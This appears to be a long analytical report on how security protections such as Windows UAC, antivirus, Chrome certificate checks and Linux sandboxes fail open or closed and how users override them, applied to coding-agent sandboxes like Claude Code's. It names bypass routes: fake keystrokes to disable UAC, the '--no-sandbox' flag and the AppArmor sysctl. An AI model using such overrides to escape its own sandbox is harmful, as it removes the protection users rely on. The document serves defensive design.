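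Windows 7 replaced Vista's all-or-nothing choice with a four-position slider. The top position behaved like Vista. The new default prompted only when a program from outside Windows requested administrator rights, and gave most of Windows' own components those rights without a prompt. The next position down prompted in the same cases but didn't dim the screen, so the prompt no longer appeared on the secure desktop. The bottom position turned UAC off.

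DeVaan describes the test behind the default. Microsoft gave half of a group of ordinary users of an early build the Vista behavior and the other half the quieter setting. People found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session, which happened in 1 in 6.7 sessions with the Vista behavior and 1 in 24 with the quieter setting. The two groups had about the same rate of malware infection, measured by how often Microsoft's Defender program removed something.

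DeVaan's result on irritation is fairly convincing. The malware result is weaker, because DeVaan gives neither the number of people nor the length of the test, and infections may have been too rare in either group to show a difference. DeVaan also doesn't report how many people in each group turned UAC off, which a less annoying default was supposed to prevent. In April 2009 Microsoft predicted 29% fewer prompts overall, according to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*.

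Critics thought Microsoft had given up too much security, and OSNews' *Windows 7's UAC is broken and insecure* asked whether it was wise to do so for usability gains that might be only perceived. In the most damaging example, a malicious program could turn UAC off without the user noticing by sending fake keystrokes to the control panel. This was possible in the beta because the UAC slider counted as an ordinary Windows setting, and the default allowed changes to Windows settings without a prompt.

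DeVaan at first replied that this was no vulnerability, because the malware would already have to be running. Dozens of readers answered that they accepted the new default and wanted a prompt only for changes to the UAC level. Microsoft agreed within days. Its *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* compared the setting to a password, which a user can change only by entering the old one. The change added almost no prompts, since most people change the level once if at all, and it removed the easiest way to turn off the protection that remained. A coding agent that can edit its own sandbox settings should likewise need the user's approval to change them.

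A second objection still applied to the finished product. A program with ordinary rights could insert its code into Explorer, the Windows file manager, and use Explorer's exemption to gain administrator rights without a prompt. Russinovich admitted this but argued that the default was "no more or less secure" against malware than the Vista setting, because malware could get past the prompts too. For example, it could wait for the user to run an unsigned installer called Setup.exe and swap in a malicious file with the same name. The prompt would look identical, so even a careful user would approve it.

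I think this argument is a good defense of the default, but it also weakens the case for the prompt. If careful readers can be fooled as easily as careless ones, then removing some prompts loses little security, and the remaining prompts can't add much either. Russinovich and DeVaan both accept that UAC is not a "security boundary", Microsoft's term for a barrier the company commits to defending. They value it mainly for moving software away from relying on administrator rights, and malware that relied on those rights did stop working properly.

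### Administrator Protection

Windows 11 has a stricter successor to UAC, which Microsoft describes in *Administrator protection*. Under UAC, a program with administrator rights shares the user's profile with ordinary programs, so malware can plant something there for the privileged program to load. Under the new system, Windows creates a hidden administrator account with its own profile. When the user approves a request, Windows issues a token from that account and destroys the token when the program closes. The user must confirm each approval through Windows Hello, with a PIN, face or fingerprint. Windows' own components can no longer gain administrator rights without a prompt, which reverses the compromise of 2009.

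Google Project Zero's *Windows Administrator Protection* describes Administrator Protection as a third UAC mechanism because it reuses the same code for granting rights. The feature removes some ways to bypass the prompt, but users can still approve a prompt without reading it. Entering a PIN takes more effort than clicking "yes", which might make users pause, or they might start entering it out of habit.

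Compatibility problems have delayed the feature. Microsoft included it, off by default, in a preview update in October 2025. On November 17, Microsoft added a notice to *October 28, 2025—KB5067036 (OS Builds 26200.7019 and 26100.7019) Preview* (2025) that the feature would arrive later, and disabled it while dealing with a problem affecting applications. Microsoft resumed the rollout on August 27, 2026, with the feature still off by default, according to its *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026). Pureinfotech's *KB5124008 (build 26200.9445) for Windows 11 drops* (2026) reports that the September security update then brought the feature to the stable version of Windows.

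In April 2026, Microsoft still described the feature in its documentation as a new security boundary and promised to fix any reported security bugs. In the August notes, Microsoft says that the feature is "not classified as a formal security boundary" and that it makes attacks harder by separating the profiles.

In the discussion under Brink's forum guide, *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*, two people say they found Administrator Protection on after the update, although its stated default is off, and went back to the old mode. Another says services from AMD and Logitech requested administrator rights at every login. These are anecdotes, but they resemble the complaints about Vista, and software makers again need time to adapt.

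Developers may have to do without the feature for longer. The April documentation advises against enabling it on machines that need Hyper-V, Microsoft's virtual machine system, or WSL, which runs Linux programs and can host agents' Linux sandboxes. It also tells users to disable the feature temporarily if it blocks an application's update. Turning it off and turning it back on each require a restart, and the user must remember to turn it back on. Vendor-approved instructions like this can easily lead to the lasting override described in the exposure model.

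Microsoft is testing a Windows 11 settings page that checks whether essential protections are active and lists any that are missing (Huculak, 2026, *Windows 11 will finally tell you which essential security protections your PC*). Such a check could help users reverse a forgotten override sooner. It would not detect users who leave every protection on but approve every prompt.

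## Antivirus: switched off, expired, or told to skip folders

Antivirus software usually works without asking the user anything, so it largely avoids the habitual clicking that weakened User Account Control. It can still stop protecting a machine in three ways. The user may turn it off. Its license may expire, or it may stop receiving signatures, the descriptions it uses to recognize known malware. Or it may keep running but skip folders the user has excluded. Developers have a particular reason to exclude folders, because scanning slows their builds.

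### How many computers had no working antivirus

The largest figures come from Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool, which most of its users receive monthly through Windows Update. The tool removes some common malware and, if the administrator has agreed, reports whether antivirus is running. *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report Volume 14* (Alyias, Henry and colleagues, 2013) used these reports to show that in an average month in the second half of 2012, about 24% of reporting computers had no real-time antivirus running or had an out-of-date product.

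The figures don't show how many people had chosen this. According to Alyias and colleagues, some users disable antivirus because they think it slows the machine, because they see no need for it, or because they want to run a program it would remove. Others never pay to keep the trial version that came with the computer, and some malware turns antivirus off. Microsoft's *Latest Security Intelligence Report Shows 24 Percent of PCs are Unprotected* also mentions people who pause their antivirus and forget to turn it back on. In the exposure model, people who forget have a lasting override they never chose.

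Windows 8 gives the best hint of how many people disable antivirus deliberately, because it was the first version to include real-time antivirus by default. Only 7–8% of Windows 8 computers were unprotected, compared with 28–32% on the original release of Windows 7. Alyias and colleagues think that many or most of the unprotected Windows 8 users may have switched the protection off. If so, the share who did was somewhat below the 12% of Vista sessions with User Account Control off. But Windows 8 had been on sale for just over two months, so people had little time to get annoyed with the antivirus or to let a trial product lapse.

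Including antivirus in Windows changed why machines were unprotected. Windows Report's *Over half of unprotected Windows 7 machines don’t run any AV software*, which covers Microsoft's data from 2017, says that many unprotected Windows 10 machines had out-of-date signatures, and that on others the user had "snoozed" real-time monitoring.

### Why the infection rates don't prove cause

In the 2012 data, the removal tool found malware on 11.6 to 13.6 of every 1,000 unprotected computers, depending on the month, and on 1.4 to 3.8 of every 1,000 protected ones. On average, unprotected computers were 5.5 times as likely to be infected. Alyias and colleagues conclude that installing and using antivirus can cut infections by more than 80%, which is the same ratio with the difference attributed to the software.

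The ratio could be much larger than the true effect, because the tool recorded infection and protection at the same moment. If malware had disabled the antivirus, the computer counted as unprotected and infected, even though it had been protected when the malware arrived.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Take a million computers, of which 240,000 are unprotected. If 12.5 per 1,000 unprotected computers are infected, and the rate among protected computers is 5.5 times lower, about 3,000 unprotected and 1,700 protected computers are infected. If malware had disabled the antivirus on half of those 3,000 (a share invented for this example), moving them to the protected group would cut the ratio from 5.5 to about 1.5.

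The two groups of users also differed in other ways. On Windows 8, Microsoft's products most often detected Keygen, a family of tools for unlocking pirated software. Alyias and colleagues suggest that some people disable antivirus to use these tools. Those people probably download riskier files in general. The original release of Windows 7 had the largest share of unprotected computers, and its users had not installed the service pack, so they may have neglected other updates too.

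The ratio also varied by country, from 14.0 in Georgia to 1.6 in Korea. Two threats spreading in Korea, a fake security product and a program that downloads other malware, hit protected and unprotected computers about equally.

Data on expired antivirus are somewhat more convincing, since there is no obvious reason malware would cause a subscription to lapse. SC Magazine's *Microsoft report explores dangers of running expired security software* gives infection rates for home and other unmanaged computers running Windows 8 and 8.1: 0.6% with up-to-date antivirus, 2.2% with an expired product and 2.4% with none. About 10% of these computers had an expired product. Careless users may be more likely to let a subscription lapse, so these figures don't prove that the lapse caused the extra infections either. But they suggest that an expired product protects hardly better than none, while the user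 may still see its icon and feel protected.

### Two studies of people using their own computers

*A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment modeled on a medical trial. The researchers sold identical Windows 7 laptops with Trend Micro antivirus to 50 people around a Montreal university. The participants used the laptops as their own for four months and brought them in for monthly checks.

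The antivirus detected threats on 19 of the 50 machines. The researchers infer that at least 38% of the machines would have become infected without it, but that claim is probably too strong, because some of the detected files might never have run. On 10 machines, the monthly checks found threats that the antivirus had missed, though these were mostly adware and unwanted browser toolbars.

Technical skill did not keep people away from malware. The researchers counted nine participants as experts because they had set up a home network, built a web page and installed an operating system. Seven of the nine encountered a threat, compared with 16 of the other 41. With so few experts, the size of the difference is very uncertain, but the result counts against the idea that developers' skill lets them safely go without protection.

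*Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues, 2018) reports what participants in a trial thought of an antivirus set to show a pop-up only when it detected something. They rated its interference at 3.0 to 3.4 out of 10, and in each month between 60% and 72% said a pop-up comforted them because it showed that the antivirus was working. People seem to accept a protection easily when it rarely interrupts them. The trial did not measure how often people disable antivirus. The researchers managed the product from their own server and barred participants from installing another.

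*Do or Do Not, There Is No Try* (Forget, Pearman and colleagues, 2016) came closer to addressing how users disable protection. It used the Security Behavior Observatory, a panel of home users who let researchers monitor their computers. The team analyzed data from 73 machines over nine months and interviewed 15 of the owners, whose median age was 63. The team could then compare what the owners believed about their protection with what their machines were running.

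One participant, called Agnes in the paper, said she had uninstalled Norton about a year earlier because she felt she didn't need it. Norton was still installed but not running, and the researchers suspect she had let the subscription expire. Betty and her husband thought a program called "Fix-it" was protecting her computer. The computer had once had a set of utilities with that name, but they included no antivirus, and someone had removed them months before.

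Forget and colleagues classed eight of the 15 as engaged, meaning that they wanted to control their computer's security themselves, and seven as disengaged. The engaged users' machines were not reliably safer. Disengaged users were less likely to change a setting. When the interviewer asked Hailey whether she had ever disabled her antivirus, she said, "I would not know how to do that." A study of 15 mostly older volunteers can't establish how common any of this is. Developers are likely to be much more like the engaged group, because they know how to turn antivirus off and their work gives them a reason to.

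### Why developers exclude folders

Real-time antivirus scanning uses a filter attached to the file system. When a program opens a file, the filter makes the program wait until the scan is finished. The delay is too short to notice when someone opens a document, but a software build may open tens of thousands of small source files, libraries and intermediate results. If it opens 50,000 files one after another and each scan takes a millisecond, the scans add 50 seconds. Scanners can skip files they have already checked, but a build keeps creating new ones.

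A developer can avoid the delay by excluding the project folder. Microsoft's *Dev Drive* (2023) acknowledges that developers often do this. Herley's test helps explain why. Suppose every exposure in the Montreal trial would have become an infection, and each infection would have taken up ten hours of the user's time. Antivirus would then have saved the average participant 3.8 hours in four months, or just under two minutes a day. Scanning could easily delay someone who waits for builds all day by more than that, and excluding one folder gives up only part of the protection.

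As with the stolen cloud keys, this leaves out the harm to the developer's employer. Project folders also hold strangers' repositories and their downloaded dependencies, so excluding a folder leaves some of the least trustworthy files on the machine unscanned. The exclusion does not expire. Antivirus still appears to be on, so the removal tool's statistics would presumably count the computer as protected. Some coding agents have a comparable setting that exempts chosen commands from the sandbox.

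### Overrides that end, and a faster way to scan

Microsoft has made it harder to leave its own antivirus, Defender, switched off. If a user turns off real-time protection in the Windows Security app, Windows turns it back on after a short time. Defender also takes over when another company's product expires and stops protecting the machine. Tamper protection, which Microsoft added in 2019, stops other programs from changing Defender's main settings, even if they have administrator rights. On a machine that no organization manages, the user can still change those settings in the app.

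These measures work well for someone who needs the antivirus off once. A developer with slow builds would have to turn it off again every day, so a folder exclusion is more attractive because it stays in place. On unmanaged machines, tamper protection doesn't lock the exclusion list either.

In 2023 Microsoft offered developers an alternative called Dev Drive, a separate storage volume for code and package caches. On a Dev Drive, Defender runs in "performance mode", which lets a program open a file immediately and scans the file afterwards. Microsoft says this protects less than ordinary real-time scanning but significantly more than an exclusion, which prevents scanning altogether. A malicious build script could start running before Defender scanned it, but Defender could still detect it afterwards.

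*Dev Drive and Copy-on-Write for Developer Performance* (Microsoft, 2023) and *Copy-on-Write performance and debugging* (Mavrinac, 2024) report build tests in more detail than the announcement does. Some of the tests added copy-on-write, which does not duplicate a file's data until a program changes it.

| Microsoft's build tests | Improvement | Defender's setting |
| :- | -: | :- |
| Dev Drive, various projects, 2023 | Up to 30% | Performance mode |
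| Dev Drive, over 500 C# projects, 2023 | 14% | Code folder excluded |
| The same, with copy-on-write | 28% | Code folder excluded |
| Dev Drive with copy-on-write, large internal codebases, 2024 | Up to 43%, often 10% or more | Not given |

None of these tests isolates the effect of performance mode. In the C# tests, the engineers excluded the code folder from scanning both before and after the change, so the whole gain came from the file system. They called this exclusion "a commonly deployed configuration". The tests don't show how much slower performance mode is than an exclusion, which a developer would want to know before giving one up.

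A developer might still switch because the new file system may save more time than deferred scanning adds. The developer would then get faster builds and keep some scanning, which is a better offer than slower builds for the sake of security.

Setting up a Dev Drive takes more effort than adding an exclusion, though. According to Microsoft's *Set up a Dev Drive on Windows 11*, the user needs administrator rights and at least 50 GB of free space, and can't convert an existing volume. Performance mode applies only while the drive is trusted. If someone moves the drive to another computer, Windows treats it as an ordinary volume until a user marks it as trusted there. An administrator can still remove antivirus from every Dev Drive on a computer with one command, but Microsoft's guide warns against doing so.

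### When the security product stops the machine

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which many large organizations use to detect attacks. Part of Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel, where the update caused an invalid memory read that crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. Airlines canceled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about an hour and a half, but many machines kept crashing at every restart, and administrators had to repair them by hand.

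This was a crash, not a deliberate choice to fail closed, but it shows the harm a security product can do when it stops people's work on many machines at once. An agent that refuses to run a command does far less damage, because the user still has a working computer to fix the problem with. But the agent's maker also sends updates to many users at the same time, and a faulty one could keep the sandbox from starting on all their machines within hours. Users can't repair such a fault themselves, so if the agent refuses to run, they may turn the sandbox off before the maker sends a correction.

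## Chrome: a certificate check that gives way and a sandbox that refuses

Google's Chrome browser has had a certificate check that failed open and a sandbox that fails closed. For years, when Chrome could not find out whether a website's certificate was still valid, it loaded the page anyway, so attackers could get past the check by making it fail. Chrome on Linux exits when it cannot start its sandbox, but users could get around this with a flag named in the error message.

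### A check that may get no answer

A website that uses HTTPS, the encrypted version of HTTP, presents a certificate in which an outside organization, called a certificate authority, confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. In the early 2010s certificates commonly lasted a year or more, and someone who stole a bank's private key could impersonate the bank until the certificate expired. The authority can revoke a certificate early, but that helps only if browsers receive the revocation information.

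Browsers used to ask the certificate authority's server whether a certificate had been revoked, through a protocol called OCSP. If the server doesn't answer, a browser can reject the certificate ("hard-fail") or accept it ("soft-fail"). Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, writes in *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post on the blog ImperialViolet, that everyone chose to soft-fail.

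Browser makers had good reasons not to block a page when a revocation check could not be completed. A hotel's Wi-Fi login page often uses HTTPS while the network blocks all other traffic, including OCSP, so a hard-fail browser would reject the page guests need to get online. With hard-fail, attackers could also take down thousands of sites by flooding one certificate authority's server. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), Langley imagines a six-hour outage at Verisign and suggests that websites might then reconsider using HTTPS at all. Site owners, like blocked users, could respond to a refusal by dropping the protection entirely.

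Langley also tested what users saw when the check failed, using a proxy that let encrypted connections through but answered every revocation check with an error. Internet Explorer 8 loaded pages with no sign of a problem. Firefox 3.6 only removed a label that marked more thoroughly vetted certificates, and Langley didn't notice until a reader pointed it out. Chrome on Windows loaded pages but showed a warning icon, which it also used for pages mixing encrypted and unencrypted content. Langley suspected that many people would ignore it.

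### When the attacker causes the failure

To use the bank's stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the traffic between a customer and the bank. Someone who runs a fake Wi-Fi network in a café can do that, and so can a government that controls the cables into a country. Either attacker can also intercept the customer's OCSP requests and only has to drop them. The browser then gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate.

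An attacker close to the bank's servers usually can't block a customer's requests to the certificate authority. In 2011 Langley thought the check would work in this case, but he was more pessimistic in the 2014 post. An OCSP answer stays valid for several days, so the attacker can save one from before the revocation and present it with the certificate. The attacker can also get a new certificate from another authority. Authorities confirm who owns a site by sending an email or looking for a particular web page, and an attacker who controls the site can pass that test.

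Langley's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (ImperialViolet, 2012) compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The exposure model leaves this problem out because it treats faults as accidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that the check works on 99% of connections and that attackers block it on every connection they attack. Only 1% of connections are unprotected, but they include all the attacks, so the check prevents none.

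Langley made an exception for signed programs. An attacker who emails someone a malicious program signed with a stolen key usually can't interfere with that person's network, so an online check of the signature will probably get through. That makes the check worth having even if it soft-fails.

A missing sandbox package is more like the emailed program, because a repository's author usually can't control which packages a developer has installed. A tool that runs unprotected on the few machines without bubblewrap still protects the others. But if the repository can make the sandbox fail, this is like the café's Wi-Fi, and a tool that falls back to running unprotected gives no protection against that repository.

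Some people thought browsers should hard-fail, meaning refuse to connect when they couldn't complete a revocation check. GRC, a small security software company, recommended an optional Firefox setting that did this. According to GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?*, the company had used the setting since it first appeared and had "never encountered a single problem". That is weak evidence about what would happen if every browser hard-failed. Attackers have little reason to target a certificate authority's server when only a few volunteers hard-fail, and anyone who had trouble with hotel Wi-Fi could turn the setting off.

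### Lists that browsers download in advance

In 2012 Langley announced a plan to stop most online checks in Chrome. The checks were ineffective and slow. A successful one typically took about 300 milliseconds, and the average was nearly a second. Chrome would instead download a list of revoked certificates, called a CRLSet, through its update system.

The list makes the attack much harder to time. Suppose Chrome downloads a new list at home on Monday and the user visits the café on Tuesday. Blocking Chrome's connection to Google on Tuesday doesn't help the attacker, because the list is already on the laptop. The attacker would have to block updates continuously from the moment of the revocation.

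But the list was far from complete. Langley conceded in his 2014 post that it could not handle large numbers of revocations, such as those that followed the Heartbleed bug that year. When GRC criticized Google for this, Langley replied in ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014) that the lists were meant for emergencies, so that Google could respond without releasing a new version of the browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, introduced a similar list called OneCRL in 2015. Its later system, CRLite, compresses revocation data so that the browser can store a far more comprehensive record and check it without contacting a server.

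These lists had a serious test in October 2026, when a researcher reported that the private keys of eight certificates belonging to the authority eMudhra had been compromised. An attacker with any one of the keys could impersonate any website. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) attributes the compromise to weak random numbers and says a CRLSet update protected Chrome users without a restart. According to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla finished blocking the certificates in Firefox less than three hours after it received the report.

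Other software remained at risk for longer. Jackson (2026), in *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, notes that many programs don't use revocation information at all. On a Mac, the system blocked the certificates, but the built-in download tool `curl` still accepted them. Jackson also told software makers that no action was needed for programs that reliably check for revocation and reject a certificate when they get no answer. This hard-fail approach works for a program whose maker can ensure that an answer is nearly always available.

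Certificate authorities have meanwhile been ending online checks. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, shut down its OCSP service on August 6, 2025. At its peak that year, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, because each request shows the authority which site someone at a particular internet address is visiting. Google's certificate authority postponed its OCSP shutdown to May 1, 2026, after some users asked for more time, according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

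Langley's preferred solution in 2011 was to make certificates last only a few days. A site's server would regularly fetch a new one, and the authority would revoke a certificate by not renewing it. Browsers could then refuse every expired certificate, and a six-hour outage at the authority would not block anyone because the old certificates would still be valid.

### How often people click through a warning

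Chrome shows a warning and asks the user whether to continue when a site's certificate has expired, names the wrong site or comes from an unknown authority. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how often people continued past these warnings, as well as warnings about sites that spread malware and about phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. The data covered 25.4 million warnings in May and June 2013 and came from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share it.

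| Share of warnings that users clicked through | Firefox | Chrome |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The Firefox figure for certificates comes from a test version and a much smaller sample, about 11,000 warnings. In five of the six cases, most people turned back. Home users of Windows Vista approved about 90% of User Account Control prompts, though most of those probably concerned programs that people wanted to run. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, while badly configured websites often triggered certificate warnings. People have reason to trust a warning more if it is usually right. If they do, users of an agent that warns of a missing sandbox before thousands of harmless commands would probably click past the warning at a rate closer to Chrome's 70% for certificates.

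Technical skill may make people bolder. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux gives no protection against phishing. Users of Chrome's daily test version clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings. The pattern was inconsistent, because Linux users clicked through Chrome's malware warnings less often than Windows users did. Akhawe and Felt also knew nothing else about the users, so they had to treat Linux and test versions as rough signs of skill. Still, the results fit the Montreal antivirus trial, where the experts encountered plenty of malware. These findings are discouraging for a tool whose users are all developers.

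Chrome asked users to override the warning again on every visit, while Firefox stored a permanent exception by default. Users unticked the box for this exception only 21.3% of the time that they saw it. Akhawe and Felt point out that this difference complicates comparisons of the browsers' click-through rates. Suppose a user turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. In Chrome that counts as nine click-throughs out of ten warnings, and in Firefox as one out of two, though the user behaved identically.

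### Better warnings, and no way past them

Chrome's developers tested how much the warning's design mattered by showing some users a copy of Firefox's warning. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues report in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* that the share of users who clicked through fell from 67.9% to 56.1%. Requiring an extra click had almost no effect, since 98% of the people who made the first click also made the second. They estimate that design explained between a third and a half of the difference in click-through between the browsers.

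A later redesign by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, described in *Improving SSL Warnings*, worked much better. It made the button that leads back to safety bright blue and hid the link to the site behind the word "Advanced". In their experiment, people obeyed 58.3% of the new warnings, compared with 30.9% of the old ones and 32.1% of those with the old design but simpler wording. When the new warning reached all Chrome users in August 2014, the share obeyed rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% four months later.

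The redesign did not make people understand the warning. In a survey question with two possible answers, only 49.2% of those who saw the new text knew that someone might read their email, compared with 37.7% of those who saw the old text. Even the higher figure is no better than guessing. A coding agent could use the same design, with a prominent button to install the missing package and a less visible link to continue without it. But users who can't find the link may change tools. In an earlier laboratory study, some participants asked to switch browsers because they couldn't get past Firefox's warning. Felt and colleagues could not measure how many Chrome users switched browsers.

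A website can use HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) to make browsers connect to it only through HTTPS and remove the link that lets users past a certificate error. Chrome also comes with a list of sites that have asked to be treated this way. In Akhawe and Felt's data, 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings could not be bypassed because of HSTS or a related feature, compared with 1% in Firefox, whose built-in list was much shorter.

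Refusal is easier to justify here because the site's owner has asked for it and can repair the certificate. Customers who can't reach their bank's site will complain to the bank. An organization that requires a coding agent's sandbox through managed settings, which its users can't change, would be in a similar position if it also made sure the sandbox could start on every machine.

Chrome's newest warning shows that such a change may need years of preparation. Since October 2026, Chrome has asked every user before connecting to a public site without HTTPS. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for 30–45% of page visits in 2015 and 95–99% by around 2020. Google offered the warning as an option in 2022 and tried it on a small share of users. It then planned to turn it on in April 2026 for more than a billion people who had chosen stronger protection.

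By the time Chrome's warning about insecure sites was turned on for everyone, few users were seeing it. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes early figures from Google showing that nearly 95% of desktop users got no such warning in a given week, and that less than 1% got three or more. After a user approves a site, Chrome does not ask again unless the user stays away for at least two weeks, so unused approvals expire on their own. Chrome also exempts home routers and company intranets, which can't easily get a trusted certificate. For an agent's maker, the equivalent would be to make refusal the default only when nearly every machine can start the sandbox, and to treat unsupported platforms separately.

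### "No usable sandbox"

A web page may contain code that exploits a bug in the browser. Chrome runs pages in separate sandboxed processes so that a successful attack on one process doesn't immediately reach the user's files. On Linux, Chrome isolates these processes with a user namespace or with an older helper program that runs as root. It then uses seccomp to filter their system calls.

If neither the namespace nor the helper is available, Chrome exits with the error "No usable sandbox!" The message links to documentation for a proper repair and offers `--no-sandbox` to users who want to "live dangerously". Users can copy this one-word flag from the screen, but the repair may require administrator rights and some knowledge of the kernel.

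The `--no-sandbox` flag also removes more protection than the fault does. On a machine without user namespaces, seccomp usually still works, but the flag turns it off too. Chrome has other flags that disable individual layers, though the error message doesn't suggest them.

Typing `--no-sandbox` at a terminal turns off Chrome's sandbox for one launch, and Chrome shows a bar at the top of the window warning that "stability and security will suffer". But the flag often ends up in a script or configuration file, where it applies to every launch until somebody removes it.

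Developers have two reasons to use Chrome's `--no-sandbox` flag in containers. Docker's default rules stop an ordinary process from creating a user namespace, which Chrome's sandbox normally uses. Many container images also run everything as root, and Chrome refuses to start as root without the flag. Developers who test websites in containers therefore often pass the flag through Puppeteer or other libraries that control Chrome from a program. Microsoft's Playwright, a similar library, has long left the sandbox off unless the developer asks for it. These browsers usually run without a window, so nobody sees the warning bar.

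Running a test script with Chrome's sandbox off is reasonable if the browser opens only the company's own website in a container that the developer deletes afterwards, but less so if someone later reuses the script to collect data from strangers' sites. The container may still protect the rest of the machine, but a hostile page that takes over the browser can reach whatever else is in the container, including passwords for the test accounts.

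The flag also spread through Electron, a framework for building desktop applications from Chrome's open-source code. Electron applications, such as Visual Studio Code and Slack, have the same sandbox requirements as Chrome, but some developers distribute theirs as an AppImage, a single file that people can run without installing anything. An AppImage can't supply the helper that runs as root, so the application won't start where user namespaces are unavailable. Some packagers avoid complaints by adding `--no-sandbox` to the launcher. People who click the icon never see the application refuse to start, and most probably don't know that the sandbox is off.

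The exposure model assumes that each blocked user decides separately whether to use the override. Here one packager decides for everyone who downloads the application, including people whose machines could have started the sandbox. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many programs run this way. Searching public code for the flag would show how many files contain it, but not how often that code runs or whether it opens only trusted pages.

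### Why Ubuntu restricted user namespaces

The privileges that a process has inside a user namespace can also help attackers. For example, they let an ordinary user set firewall rules for a private network, which makes the kernel run code that the user could not otherwise reach. If that code has a bug, an attacker may be able to escape the namespace and take over the whole machine. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* explains that attackers have repeatedly used user namespaces to exploit kernel flaws.

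Loutfi (2023), in *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10*, announced a restriction that lets a program without special privileges create a user namespace only if it has an AppArmor profile allowing this. The restriction was optional when Ubuntu 23.10 came out in October 2023. Ubuntu's developers planned to turn it on by default in a later update, after collecting feedback, and it is part of the long-term support version 24.04.

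The developers knew that the restriction would break legitimate programs. According to *Unprivileged user namespace restrictions break various applications*, a page on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, they searched all of Ubuntu's archive for programs that create user namespaces, then investigated each package they found. They wrote profiles for the programs that needed one. Ubuntu 24.04 comes with profiles for Chrome, Firefox, Visual Studio Code, Slack and Steam, among others.

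They could not search software that people get elsewhere. A profile also applies to a program at a particular location, so the profile for the installed copy of Chrome doesn't cover a copy that an automation library downloads into the user's home directory. AppImages have the same problem because they can be anywhere. These programs had worked on the previous version of Ubuntu, but after an upgrade they stopped with "No usable sandbox!", so a security improvement in the operating system gave people a new reason to use `--no-sandbox`.

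Ubuntu's developers also had to decide what their own protection should do on kernels that lack a feature its profiles depend on. Launchpad's *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default* proposes that Ubuntu check for this feature at startup and turn the restriction off if it is missing, because otherwise every program that relied on a profile would fail. The developers chose to fail open, which seems sensible because the restriction is an extra defense and such a machine is no less protected than it was under earlier versions.

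### A profile for one program or a setting for all

The narrow fix for a blocked program is to write a profile for it. A discussion on GitHub reproduces Ubuntu's profile for runc, a program that starts containers. The profile gives runc's location, marks it as "unconfined", which means the profile puts no limits on it, and contains the rule `userns`, which lets it create user namespaces. The restriction on creating them stays in force for every program without its own profile.

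The broad fix is to lift the restriction for every program by setting `kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_userns` to 0. This is a sysctl, a kernel setting that an administrator can change while the system is running. People soon had a reason to use it, because the restriction broke LXD, a container manager from Ubuntu's developer, Canonical. In October 2023, a reply on Ubuntu's discussion forum explained that newer versions of LXD had workarounds, but users of version 5.0.2 had to turn the restriction off by hand.

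| Override | What it lifts | When it ends |
| :- | :- | :- |
| AppArmor profile | The ban on user namespaces for one program | When someone removes the profile |
| Sysctl set by hand | The ban for every program | At the next restart |
| Sysctl in a configuration file | The ban for every program | When someone edits the file |
| `--no-sandbox` typed at a terminal | The sandbox of one browser or application | When the program closes |
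| `--no-sandbox` in a script or launcher | The same sandbox, at every launch | When someone edits the file |

As with SELinux, the broad setting, here a sysctl, takes much less diagnosis than a profile. To write an AppArmor profile, the user has to find the program's path and learn a little of AppArmor's language. The sysctl works for any program, and the user can copy it from a forum.

The narrow repair is also risky for programs that exist to start other programs. Launchpad's discussion gives this as the reason for not planning a profile for bubblewrap, which Ubuntu Desktop 24.04 installs by default. If bubblewrap could create user namespaces freely, any attacker could use it to run a malicious program inside one, and the restriction would stop almost nothing. AppArmor's developers later wrote a more careful profile, which lets bubblewrap set up the namespace but withholds root's powers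 from the programs it starts. On a machine without that profile, an agent that relies on bubblewrap can fail to start its sandbox even when the package is installed, as users of Codex, Cursor and Antigravity found.

For these users, turning off Ubuntu's restriction is often safer than turning off the sandbox. Changing the sysctl exposes the kernel to attacks through user namespaces, but earlier Ubuntu systems were already exposed to them. Turning off an agent's sandbox lets a malicious `make test` read the user's cloud keys without any kernel bug. An error message that has to include an override would therefore do better to list the profile first and the sysctl second, and to leave out the flag that removes the sandbox.

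## Claude Code: from a silent fallback to an optional refusal

Until March 2026, if a sandbox package was missing, Claude Code ran commands unprotected without telling the user. That month Anthropic added a warning, then an optional setting that makes Claude Code refuse to start instead. Without that setting, it still runs commands unprotected.

### What the sandbox covers

The sandbox applies to shell commands that Claude, the language model, issues. It doesn't cover Claude's own tools for reading and editing files, or MCP servers, which are separate programs that connect an agent to outside services and data. Claude Code controls those tools and servers through permission rules.

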